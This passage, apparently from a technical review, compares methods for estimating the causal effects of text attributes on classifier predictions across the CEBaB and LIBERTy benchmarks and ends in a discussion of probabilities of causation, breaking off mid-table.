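- *ConceptSHAP* divides a prediction among the attributes with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff.
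- *INLP* is the erasure algorithm from *Amnesic Probing*.
- *CausaLM* trains a new encoding that lacks the attribute.

These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings. The bottom row uses the difference between two random sets of probabilities as the estimate.

| Method | Receives the new value of the attribute | Receives predicted labels for the other attributes | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
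|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | yes | yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | yes | yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | yes | no | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | no | no | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | no | no | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | no | no | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | no | no | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | no | no | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues call Approx the best method overall. They stress that this is a poor result for the other methods, because Approx just picks a random real review with the right predicted labels. In this table, Approx is clearly best only on the norm difference. The S-Learner has the lowest L2 error, and INLP has a slightly lower cosine distance than Approx, though the gap is smaller than the variation between INLP's training runs.

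The case for Approx is stronger across all the tested classifiers, which were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older type of neural network), each with two, three and five labels. Approx had the lowest norm difference, or came within 0.01 of it, in all twelve combinations. INLP was much less consistent, with a cosine distance of 0.58 for RoBERTa but 1.00 for GPT-2, which is no better than random.

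The S-Learner's advantage on L2 probably comes from averaging. A regression predicts a typical score for a given set of labels, while Approx returns the score of a single review, which also reflects that review's peculiarities. Averaging reduces this noise but also pulls the estimates toward the average, which would explain why the S-Learner estimates the size of the effect less accurately.

Of the four internal methods, only CausaLM controlled for a confounder, the attribute most correlated with the one under study. It still did worse than INLP on L2 and cosine distance. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP benefits from working on the original model, while CausaLM trains a new one. Differences between the new model and the original that are unrelated to the attribute would then enter CausaLM's estimate.

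A low L2 error does not guarantee a useful explanation. For the LSTM with three labels, CausaLM had the lowest L2 error of all the methods, 0.53, but its cosine distance was 1.00 and its norm difference was 0.52. One would expect this pattern from estimates close to zero, as in the last row of the invented example.

### Unequal information

The ranking partly reflects what information each method receives. INLP and CausaLM estimate the effect of removing an attribute, but the test also includes adding praise, adding a complaint and switching between the two. If a review does not mention the service, adding praise for it should raise the predicted rating and adding a complaint should lower it, yet a method that only removes attributes gives the same estimate for both. If each edit pair in CEBaB counts once in each direction, only about 30 percent of the changes are removals. The comparison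 is therefore weak evidence of how well INLP and CausaLM estimate the effect of removal, which they were designed to do.

Labels for the other attributes seem to matter less. In a later test by Gat and colleagues, one baseline picked a random review with the new value of the attribute under study. Its cosine distance for BERT was 0.62, against 0.58 for Approx, which also matches on the other attributes. Matching helped more with the L2 error, which fell from 0.96 to 0.81.

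INLP did so well on cosine distance despite receiving neither the new value nor the other labels, so unequal information cannot explain its result. A control by Wu and colleagues points to another reason. They subtracted BERT's output for the original review from the output of a network with random weights, which was useless as a classifier. The cosine distance was 0.52, lower than for any method in the table above. The control also beat the best earlier cosine distance for the other three classifiers.

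For example, suppose the classifier gives a review the probabilities (0, 0.1, 0.9) for positive, neutral and negative, and an edit changes them to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The true effect is (0.7, 0.1, −0.8). Someone who knows nothing about the edit could guess equal probabilities for the edited text. Subtracting the original output from this guess gives an estimated effect of (0.33, 0.23, −0.57), which has a cosine distance of only 0.05 from the true effect. When a classifier is nearly certain of a label, any large change has to reduce that label's probability.

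Approx, INLP and CausaLM get this advantage automatically because they subtract the output for the original review, which CONEXP and the S-Learner do not do. A method can therefore reach a cosine distance of about 0.5 on this benchmark without any information about the attribute, which makes the scores of the first seven methods less impressive than they look beside the random row.

### Causal Proxy Models and rewriting

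Wu and colleagues next trained a copy of the classifier, called a *Causal Proxy Model*, to predict what the original classifier would return for an edited text. In one version, the copy receives the unedited review and a marker for the requested change. In the other, they replace part of the copy's internal encoding of the review with the corresponding part of its encoding of another review that has the desired attribute value.

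They trained both versions on 19,684 pairs from the full training set, which includes human edits, and on 74,574 pairs of separate real reviews whose labels differed in one attribute. Gat and colleagues later tested their learned matching space and three ways of rewriting reviews. Two used ChatGPT, one with three example edits in the prompt and one without. The third used T5, a much smaller language model, which they trained on CEBaB's human edits.

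The table shows errors for BERT with a single match or rewrite per review. The first row combines the best scores of different methods.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier score on each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Causal Proxy Model with a marker, trained on matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Causal Proxy Model with a marker, trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
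| Learned matching space | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT, three example edits | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Small differences between the two research groups' scores mean little because Gat and colleagues trained their own classifiers and gave each of the 24 kinds of attribute change equal weight instead of averaging over all pairs.

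The proxy model trained on matched reviews offers the fairest comparison with the earlier methods because it uses no human edits, and it still improves on the best earlier score for every distance. Training the proxy model on human edits reduces its errors much further, but those edits are also examples of exactly the kind of change the test measures. The extra data alone do not explain the gain, because when Wu and colleagues gave the S-Learner the same edits, its L2 error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

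With instructions alone, ChatGPT did nearly as well as a proxy model trained on almost 20,000 pairs. A rewriter has one large advantage over a proxy, which is that the real classifier scores the rewritten text, so no model has to imitate the classifier. A trained proxy needs no new text, but researchers must train a separate one for each classifier they want to explain.

Examples in the prompt can also do harm. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3, an older language model, rewrite reviews after showing it either six reviews paired with human edits or four pairs of separately written real reviews. For the LSTM, the L2 error was 0.49 with the human edits and 0.76 with the separate reviews. In one prompt that used separate reviews, the review to rewrite was a three-sentence complaint by a woman who had looked forward to visiting a celebrity chef's restaurant with her husband. GPT-3 had learned from the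 examples that the rewrite could be about a different meal, and it returned one sentence that called the service amazing and the food "alright".

Gat and colleagues also averaged over several matches or rewrites for each review. This table gives the mean of the three distances across five classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa, the smaller DistilBERT, and two Llama 2 chat models that they had not trained on restaurant reviews.

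| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new attribute value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Learned matching space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, three example edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Every method improved with averaging. Averaging over ten random reviews with the right attribute value did better than a single Approx match and almost as well as a single match from the learned space. Some of the progress among matching methods could therefore come from less noise rather than better control for confounders. That explanation does not apply to rewriting's lead over matching, which remains large even after averaging.

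Embeddings tuned to predict the star rating did badly here, although such embeddings did best in Toker and colleagues' simulated tests. With one match, the tuned embeddings gave a cosine distance of 0.79 for BERT, which was worse than using a random review.

These scores come from language models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may write better counterfactuals, but high scores on CEBaB would not reliably show this, because Abraham and colleagues published the edits in 2022 and a newer model may have seen them in training. Toker and colleagues kept the averaged ICaCE error in their own 2026 benchmark.

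Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second dataset, the tweets for which GPT-4 had written both the variations and the reference counterfactuals. For a classifier trained on the original labels, ChatGPT's rewrites had an L2 error of 0.36, while the learned matching space had 0.71 and Approx 0.73. The order is the same as on CEBaB. But here one language model's rewrites served as the reference for another's, so patterns that the two share would not count as errors. Matching was also harder here, because the candidate tweets were always about a different subject from the original.

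### How well the edits represent the missing reviews

CEBaB's editors knew about the meal only from the original review, so an editor asked to praise the service had to invent something to praise. The natural way was to replace the complaint and keep the other sentences. Like the toy edit of the lobster review, such edits are better for estimating the direct effect than the total effect.

Language models also start from the original text, which may give them an advantage over matching, because they imitate the procedure that produced the reference as well as approximating the missing review. T5's lead over ChatGPT fits this explanation, since T5 had learned directly from the CEBaB editors' rewrites. But staying close to the original also matters outside the benchmark, because an individual effect concerns one diner and one evening, and a match from another diner changes both.

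Some edits are far from minimal. Abraham and colleagues measured how many characters an editor had inserted, deleted or replaced, as a share of the length of the longer text. For the toy edit from "but rude waiter" to "and friendly waiter", this share is 0.18. In the real data, the distribution has one peak around 0.28 and another around 0.77. A large share does not by itself mean a bad edit, because deleting a long complaint also produces one. But a random sample of pairs that they published includes several edits that changed more than the attribute:

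| First text | Second text | Intended difference | Change in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" | "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" | Removes a complaint about ambiance | 1 to 5 |
| "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." | "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant." | Adds a complaint about noise | 3 to 1 |
| Calls the food disgusting and "very unreasonable", and the staff friendly | Mentions only the friendly staff | Removes a complaint about food | 2 to 5 |

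In the first pair, the editors replaced general dislike with general delight. Three of the five labellers read the first text as a complaint about ambiance, and most found no clear opinion about ambiance in the second, so the pair passed. A classifier that moves from one star to five would be rating both texts correctly, but the benchmark attributes the whole change to ambiance. On average, removing a complaint about ambiance adds only 0.91 stars to the human rating. The second edit removed the mention of the hotel along with the neutral tone. The third removed "very unreasonable", which may have referred to the prices, an attribute CEBaB does not label.

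The labels also don't specify how strong an opinion is. One editor can make a restaurant "a bit noisy" and another "extremely loud", and both edits count as negative about noise. Abraham and colleagues collected 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal. In most of the 132 pairs where both edits had an agreed star rating, the two ratings differed by at most one star. They regard this variation as minor. But changing bad service to good also raises the rating by one star on average, so the choice of editor can matter a great deal for a single review.

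Because of this variation, even a language model that imitated the editors perfectly would have some error. Suppose three edits of a review are equally likely, and they raise the probability of a good rating by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. CEBaB contains only one of them. A model that chose among the three just as editors do would have an average error of 0.089. Always estimating their average, 0.3, would reduce the error to 0.067, which is one reason averaging over rewrites helps. Averaging also fits the definition of the individual effect used by Abraham and colleagues, which holds the dining experience fixed but averages over the ways of writing about it.

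Researchers could use the duplicate edits to measure the ICaCE error between two people. They would run a classifier on both edits in each pair, treating one as the reference and the other as the estimate. Abraham and colleagues reported only how the star ratings differed. Without that measurement, it is hard to say whether ChatGPT's L2 error of 0.45 leaves much room for improvement.

A RoBERTa classifier that had to identify which of the ten most productive editors had written a text was right 14 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Individual editors' habits were therefore hard to detect. The test does not show whether edited reviews as a group differ from the ones that diners wrote.

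Several features make CEBaB easier than many real applications. The reviews are short, and opinions about food, service, ambiance and noise often occupy separate phrases. The classifiers' predictions also depend mostly on these four attributes. Each classifier kept more than 90 percent of its above-chance accuracy when Abraham and colleagues reduced its encoding to four directions, one for each attribute. Unlabelled confounders can cause little error in such a case.

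The test set also leaves out many ambiguous reviews. If the labellers failed to agree on even one text in a family, the whole family went into the training data. They agreed on a star rating for 88 percent of texts, and families have about 6.6 texts each, so this rule would exclude 57 percent of families if disagreements were independent. The true share is probably lower, because disagreements tend to cluster in the same families, but the remaining reviews are still clearer than average.

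CEBaB's causal graph assumes that food, service, ambiance and noise share common causes but do not affect each other. The reviews alone cannot confirm this. If slow waiters had let the food go cold, an edit that improved only the service would give the wrong reference for the total effect, and a method that estimated that effect correctly would score worse.

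## Tests against simulated data with known causes

The designers of a simulation write its causal graph, so nobody has to guess it. Toker and colleagues built three simulations for LIBERTy, a benchmark they released in January 2026 and published at a computational linguistics conference in July. In each simulation, equations determine the attributes and GPT-4o turns them into a text.

### Generating a counterfactual CV

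One simulation produces personal statements for job applications. It draws race, gender and age group at random. Every other attribute is a weighted sum of earlier attributes plus a noise term, rounded to the nearest allowed value. For example:

education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise

The resulting education level runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. Race is also a number from 0 to 3, which is a crude model of society. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the test, because an explanation has to describe the classifier, not the labour market.

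Consider an invented applicant, a Black woman aged 33 to 44. Her codes are 0 for race, 0 for gender and 1 for age group. Pearl's first step, inferring the noise, is easy here because the program stored the values. The second step changes gender to 1 (male), and the third recomputes everything that depends on it:

| Attribute | Weighted sum | Noise | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
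| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) | 0.8 | 1.2 → bachelor's | 1.6 → master's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age | 0.3 | 1.0 → medium | 1.45 → medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education | −0.1 | 0.7 → 6–10 years | 1.0 → 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status | −0.3 | 0.2 → no | 0.4 → no |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) | 0.1 | 0.4 → no | 0.55 → yes |
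| Quality of the applicant | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) | −0.2 | 0.4 → not recommended | 1.0 → potential hire |

Two mediators, education and certificates, change along with gender, and the other three stay the same. An editor working from the original statement would probably just replace "woman" with "man". Even an editor who knew the equations could not be sure about the degree without the noise value, because switching gender changes the education level of only about four in ten simulated applicants.

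GPT-4o then writes the statement from the attribute values, a *persona* and a *template*. The persona gives background, such as why the applicant chose the profession. The template is an outline taken from a real personal statement. Both count as chance terms, so the counterfactual statement reuses them. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. With random word choice, the counterfactual statement could tell a different story for reasons unrelated to gender.

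### The datasets and the explained models

| Dataset | Text | Labels | Causal structure | Test pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with the personnel department | No, verbal or physical violence | Seven attributes influence the label, some through others | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | The disease causes seven symptoms | 932 | 311 |
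| CVs | A personal statement | Three levels of quality | Race, gender and age act through education and other attributes | 998 | 313 |

For each test text, the researchers picked three attribute changes at random and generated a counterfactual for each. The explanation methods could use about 500 other texts per dataset, none with a counterfactual. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) later reused the disease posts as one of its three test sets.

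Three of the five explained models (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5) learned their task from 1,500 simulated texts. The other two, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, were *zero-shot*, meaning they received only instructions.

### Scoring the order of effects

The first measure is the ICaCE error from CEBaB, averaged over its three distances. Toker and colleagues added an order-faithfulness score, which compares two changes to the same text. The score is the share of labels for which the method correctly identifies the change with the larger signed effect. The theorem of Gat and colleagues, by contrast, concerned the order of average effects.

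Suppose a CV classifier responds to a higher degree and to a change of gender as follows:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of the degree | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| True effect of gender | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| True difference | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Estimated effect of the degree | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Estimated effect of gender | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
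| Estimated difference | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

The two differences have the same sign for the first and third labels but not for the second, so the score is 2/3. Multiplying all the estimates by ten would not change the score, so it also works for methods that rate importance on an arbitrary scale. Guessing the order at random would score about 0.5. A method that always estimated zero would do worse, because a difference of zero matches neither sign.

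### A different ranking from CEBaB

These are the results averaged over the five explained models. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rewrites, and each matching method averaged three matches.

| Method | Error: violence | Error: disease | Error: CVs | Mean error | Mean order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, task-tuned embeddings | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, ConVecs | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
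| Matching, Approx | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence embeddings | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pre-trained embeddings | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

On CEBaB, rewriting had errors of about 0.3 and every matching method did worse. On the simulated data, rewriting comes last, and its order-faithfulness is no better than guessing. The errors aren't strictly comparable because the labels and classifiers differ, but ordinary matching has an error of about 0.5 on both benchmarks when it averages several matches. So the ranking changed mainly because rewriting did much worse and task-tuned matching did much better.

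LEACE, an erasure method, also did poorly. The researchers tested it only on the disease posts and the three trained models, where its error was 0.65 and its order-faithfulness was 0.46. As on CEBaB, many of the test changes were not removals.

Toker and colleagues also ranked whole attributes by their average effects and counted how many pairs each method put in the right order. Task-tuned matching got 84 percent right, ConVecs 82 percent and rewriting 62 percent. But for GPT-4o on the nurse interviews, rewriting ordered 20 of the 21 pairs correctly, as many as task-tuned matching did.

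### Why rewriting did worse

Toker and colleagues say rewriting succeeds on CEBaB because it resembles the small human edits that produced the reference texts. In LIBERTy, the reference texts come from the equations, which the rewriter isn't given. They argue that matching benefits from using texts generated by the same process as the reference texts.

That last advantage can't explain the reversal, because CEBaB's matches also came from the same source as its test reviews. The difference in reference texts is a better candidate. If that difference matters because a small edit leaves the mediators unchanged, rewriting should do best where there are no mediators. But rewriting did worst on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so for those five it is correct to change only the symptom itself.

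Approx and ConVecs also aim to hold the mediators fixed, but they had lower errors than rewriting on all three datasets.

The researchers also compared four prompts on the CVs, using the three trained models:

| Name of the prompt | What it tells Gemini about the other attributes | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Keep everything else unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix Confounders | Keep the listed confounders unchanged | 0.55 | 0.55 |
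| Mediators and Confounders | Keep the confounders unchanged; the mediators may need adjusting | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Fix All | Some of the listed attributes may need adjusting | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The paper calls "Mediators and Confounders" the best prompt and uses it in the main comparison, but "Fix All" did better on both measures. The name "Fix All" is misleading, because the published wording allows other attributes to change. The strictest prompt did worst, which suggests that keeping mediators unchanged makes the estimates somewhat worse. But the errors of the best and worst prompts differ by only 0.05, while task-tuned matching had an error of 0.28 for the same models and texts.

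The disease results may have another cause. Rewriting had an order-faithfulness of 0.10 when the explained model was Llama and 0.31 when it was GPT-4o. A score of 0.10 means that nine out of ten comparisons were tied or in the wrong order, which is far worse than guessing. Random errors in the edits are unlikely to produce a score this low. Many rewrites may have left the prediction unchanged or moved it in the wrong direction. Without the disease data, rewriting has a mean error of about 0.5, the same as matching on sentence embeddings or pre-trained embeddings, though its order-faithfulness is still lower.

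Vocabulary may also have favoured matching. GPT-4o's prompts already described the symptoms in words, and its posts repeat stock phrases. In the published example, the original and the counterfactual both call a mild headache "a gentle but persistent discomfort". A matched post that describes a mild headache may well contain the same phrase, while Gemini would probably use its own words. A classifier trained on these posts could make different predictions for the two descriptions. Giving Gemini the stock phrases would test this.

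The paper describes averaging for matches but not for rewrites. This difference probably matters less, because averaging ten rewrites instead of using one lowered the error on CEBaB by only 0.02 to 0.04.

The success of task-tuned matching needs a separate explanation. Its encoder is a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label as the explained models, and one of those models is also a trained DeBERTa. Two texts that are close together for the encoder are then likely to get similar scores from the classifier. The mean errors for each explained model fit this account:

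| Explained model | Task-tuned embeddings | Sentence embeddings | ConVecs | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| T5, trained | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5, trained | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Task tuning lowered the error by 0.33 for the classifier most similar to the encoder, by about 0.17 for the other two trained models, and by 0.05 or less for the zero-shot models, which were not trained on the simulated labels. For GPT-4o on the CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of all the methods. Its error was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for task-tuned matching, but its order-faithfulness was slightly lower (0.60 compared with 0.65).

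An analyst may be able to create this resemblance by training the encoder on the classifier's outputs, which would be a legitimate use of access to the classifier. But the mean error of 0.34 depends on which models were explained. The figures for GPT-4o are a better guide for a commercial language model that was not trained on the analyst's data.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs to measure how strongly each explained model responds to an attribute. They add up the absolute changes in the label probabilities and average these sums over all texts and attribute changes, which gives a value between 0 and 2. They conclude that the zero-shot models respond less to attribute changes than the trained models do, especially to changes of race, gender and age. They believe this reflects deliberate choices by developers in the last stage of training.

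The full results for the nurse interviews are less clear. The last column shows each attribute's effect on the label in the simulation.

| Attribute | Trained models | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.35–0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.74–1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Age | 0.51–1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Department | 0.57–1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Seniority | 0.65–0.83 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
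| License | 0.45–0.66 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Years as a nurse | 0.31–0.60 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Llama responds weakly to every attribute, so its low figures for race, gender and age are not evidence that it treats those three differently. GPT-4o's figure for race, 0.724, is the highest of the five models and well above the effect in the simulation.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o responds to the mention of race. In the simulation, race and gender both influence the department where a nurse works:

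department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

By this equation, a change of race moves the nurse to another department in about 63 percent of cases, and a change of gender in about 49 percent. GPT-4o's average response to a change of department is 1.203. If it responded only to the department, we would expect a sensitivity of about 0.63 × 1.203 = 0.76 for race and 0.49 × 1.203 = 0.59 for gender. The reported sensitivities are 0.724 and 0.594. The calculation is rough because the response may depend on which two departments are involved, but the department could account for nearly all of both effects.

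The low figures for CVs have a similar problem. Race and gender influence an applicant's quality only through education. GPT-4o is 37 percent less sensitive to race and 48 percent less sensitive to gender than the average of the three trained models, but it is also 37 percent less sensitive to education. A weak response to education could explain much of the weak response to race and gender. To find out whether the words about race directly affect GPT-4o's predictions, the researchers would have to change race while keeping the mediators fixed, which their equations make easy.

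The zero-shot models' prompts also make the results harder to interpret. The CV prompt instructs GPT-4o to use both professional and demographic information, and the violence prompt lists race, gender and age among the factors linked to violence. If a model responded weakly despite such instructions, that would be some evidence for the researchers' explanation. But the figures may differ with an ordinary hiring prompt that doesn't mention these attributes.

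The broader claim that zero-shot models respond less to attributes does not hold for the disease posts. Toker and colleagues show only headache and weakness in their main text, and both zero-shot models are less sensitive to these symptoms than all three trained models. Both are more sensitive than the trained models to fever and nasal congestion. The largest response of any model to any symptom is GPT-4o's response to sensitivity to light, at 0.879.

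Comparing the trained models with the simulation shows whether they learned its causal structure. Toker and colleagues judge that Qwen learned it most accurately. On the nurse interviews, Qwen's sensitivities differ from the simulated effects by 0.10 on average, and DeBERTa's by 0.23. On the CVs, however, DeBERTa's average difference is smaller, at 0.18 compared with 0.22 for Qwen. Qwen also chose the right label for only 49 percent of the CVs, while DeBERTa did so for 66 percent. Sensitivity ignores the direction of a change, so a model's prediction can change by the right amount but towards the wrong label.

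### What the simulation doesn't control

GPT-4o's wording can change even when the persona and template are fixed, because a different attribute value in the prompt can change an early word, and every later word depends on the earlier ones. In one published pair of CVs, only the applicant's socioeconomic status changes, from low to medium, while her job, age, degree and experience stay the same. But the second statement also includes claims that she led teams, increased client engagement and raised the visibility of brands, which are absent from the first.

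In the equations, socioeconomic status directly affects only volunteering. A classifier that rewards leadership would still score the second statement higher, and the benchmark would count the increase as an effect of status. This is correct under the benchmark's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text. But an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier penalizes poor applicants would get an estimate that mixes the effect of status with the effect of achievements GPT-4o happened to add.

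These incidental changes make individual effects harder for every method to predict. Task-tuned matching predicted DeBERTa's responses to the nurse interviews with an error of only 0.11, so unpredictable wording cannot have changed that classifier's predictions much. The best methods have larger errors for the other classifiers, and some of that error may come from the wording. As alternatives to temperature zero, Toker and colleagues mention averaging over several generated counterfactuals or keeping the random numbers behind each word choice, as in the Gumbel method.

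The texts are also tidier than real ones. Thirteen people checked samples and found that 94 percent of the attribute values were stated or could be inferred. They also rated the writing highly for fluency and coherence. For CVs the share was 85 percent, which the researchers think may be because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive attributes. If a CV leaves out a certificate, the classifier can't respond to it, and the measured effect of certificates will be too small.

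GPT-4o is also one of the explained models, so it makes predictions about texts that it wrote. It may detect its own way of expressing "medium socioeconomic status" more easily than a person's hints about money, so its measured sensitivities may not apply to texts written by people. Toker and colleagues respond to the general concern about synthetic text by arguing that language models write a growing share of real documents. This argument is stronger for CVs than for interviews with nurses.

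### Letting a language model supply the equations

In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) describe another way to simulate text with known effects. The user draws the causal graph and lists the allowed sentences for each variable. A language model then selects one sentence per variable, based only on the sentences selected for that variable's direct causes. They call the result a *sequence-driven structural causal model*.

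In the toy example, the weather affects both whether a runner goes to the gym and whether their marathon time will improve or worsen. To choose the last sentence, the program gives the language model the sentence about the weather and one about a friend's name. Suppose the model assigns "improve" a probability of 0.03 and "worsen" 0.01, with the rest going to other words. The program divides each probability by their total, 0.04, to get 0.75 and 0.25, then draws one of the two sentences with these probabilities.

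The user can also draw an absurd graph in which exercise and marathon time affect the weather. Bynum and Cho tried both graphs with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Holding the weather fixed weakened the correlation between exercise and marathon time when the weather was a confounder (a cause of both), and strengthened it when the weather was a collider (an effect of both). The generated data therefore followed the graph even when the graph contradicted common sense.

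To make a counterfactual, the program replaces one sentence, redraws the sentences that depend on it and keeps the rest word for word, so the applicant in the CV example could not gain new achievements by accident. But it redraws the dependent sentences with new random numbers, whereas LIBERTy reuses the original ones. If an applicant's gender changed, the new draw might give them a different degree even where the original random numbers would have left it the same.

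This problem doesn't arise in Bynum and Cho's main benchmark, which describes breast cancer patients with 14 variables. The attribute under study is the tumor's level of the protein PD-L1, which affects only the last variable, the choice of therapy. They use the language model's probability for a therapy as the outcome instead of a random choice, so they can compute each patient's effect exactly.

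They generated 1,000 datasets with each of two language models and ran standard estimators on the coded variables, without the text. With the data from Llama 3, a regression on PD-L1 alone explained 51 percent of the variation in average effects between datasets. BART, a method that combines many decision trees, explained 99.7 percent with all the variables but only 85 percent with four of them hidden. Estimates of how the effect varied between patients worsened much more when the four variables were hidden, and no method did well without them.

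The approach can also show what a language model has learned if that model supplies the equations. With GPT-2, a higher PD-L1 level had no average effect on the probability of one drug combination, but with Llama 3 it always raised that probability. Such results depend on the wording, so Bynum and Cho wrote ten versions of each sentence and tested 50 random combinations of these versions.

Users of this method don't need to invent weights such as the 0.4 in the equation for education, but they also can't choose the size of an effect. The language model may also supply a poor mechanism. In one published example, a patient takes lisinopril for high cholesterol, although the drug treats high blood pressure. To test explanations of text classifiers, researchers could combine the two approaches, taking attribute values from written equations, as in LIBERTy, and wording from fixed lists of sentences.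 This would remove the incidental changes, but the texts would read like completed forms.

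## What an average effect says about a single prediction

Suppose a hiring classifier gives each job application a score from 0 to 1. Changing the applicant from a man to a woman raises the score by 0.3 for nursing jobs and lowers it by 0.3 for engineering jobs. If half the applications are for nursing and half are for engineering, the average effect is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0. The average absolute change, which ignores direction, is 0.3.

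An employer can use the signed average to check whether the mean score would be different if all the applicants were women instead of men. In this case, it wouldn't. An auditor who wants to know how strongly gender affects the score of a typical application needs the absolute average. But a woman applying for an engineering job can't learn from either average that her gender lowered her score by 0.3.

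In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues distinguish an attribute's effect on the output for one actual text (ICaCE), its expected effect across all texts (CaCE), and the size of that expected effect regardless of direction. They measure the third with the *absolute causal concept effect* (ACaCE), which takes the absolute value of the average effect for each pair of attribute values and then averages the results. For service in their BERT classifier, the three average effects were 1.42, 0.89 and −0.45 stars, so the ACaCE is (1.42 + 0.89 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.92 stars.

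ACaCE takes the absolute value only after averaging over texts, so it would still be 0 for the hiring classifier. To detect effects that cancel, an auditor has to take the absolute value of each text's effect before averaging, as Toker and colleagues do when they measure sensitivity. But they rank whole attributes by the absolute values of averages, so their ranking would put gender last here.

The drawback of averaging absolute values is that random errors no longer cancel. Suppose a classifier ignores gender, but every rewrite moves the score by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. The signed average will be close to 0, while the absolute average will be 0.1. An auditor can estimate how much of the absolute average is noise by comparing pairs of rewrites that give the applicant the same gender.

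### What two pass rates leave open

Averages also hide information about yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an auditor runs every application through another hiring classifier twice, once with a male applicant and once with a female one, but publishes only that 70 percent pass with a man and 50 percent with a woman. These totals don't show how many applications pass only if the applicant is a man.

Let *a* be the share that pass either way. Then 0.7 − *a* pass only with a man, 0.5 − *a* pass only with a woman, and the remaining *a* − 0.2 never pass. None of these shares can be negative, so *a* must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. These are the two extremes:

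| Applications that pass | If *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either way | 50% | 20% |
| Only with a man | 20% | 50% |
| Only with a woman | 0% | 30% |
| Never | 30% | 0% |

Being a man therefore changes between 20 and 50 percent of the applications from a fail to a pass, and between 0 and 30 percent from a pass to a fail. The first share always exceeds the second by 20 percentage points, which is the average effect.

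Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If P₁ is the share of positive outcomes with the attribute and P₀ the share without it, then:

max(0, P₁ − P₀) ≤ share that the attribute turns positive ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀)

They call this share the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, because in these cases the outcome is positive with the attribute and negative without it. They also prove that the bounds are the tightest possible without further data or assumptions.

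Assuming *monotonicity* would narrow the range to a single value. Here it means that no application passes with a woman but fails with a man. The third row of the table is then 0, and exactly 20 percent of applications pass only with a man. Monotonicity may be reasonable for good service in a restaurant review, but it is false for the classifier that favors women in nursing, since even one application that passes only with a woman violates it.

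Measured attributes can narrow the bounds too, as Kuroki and Cai (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose the auditor also publishes separate rates for the two kinds of job, each with half of the applications:

| Job | Pass with a man | Pass with a woman | Pass only with a man |
|---|---|---|---|
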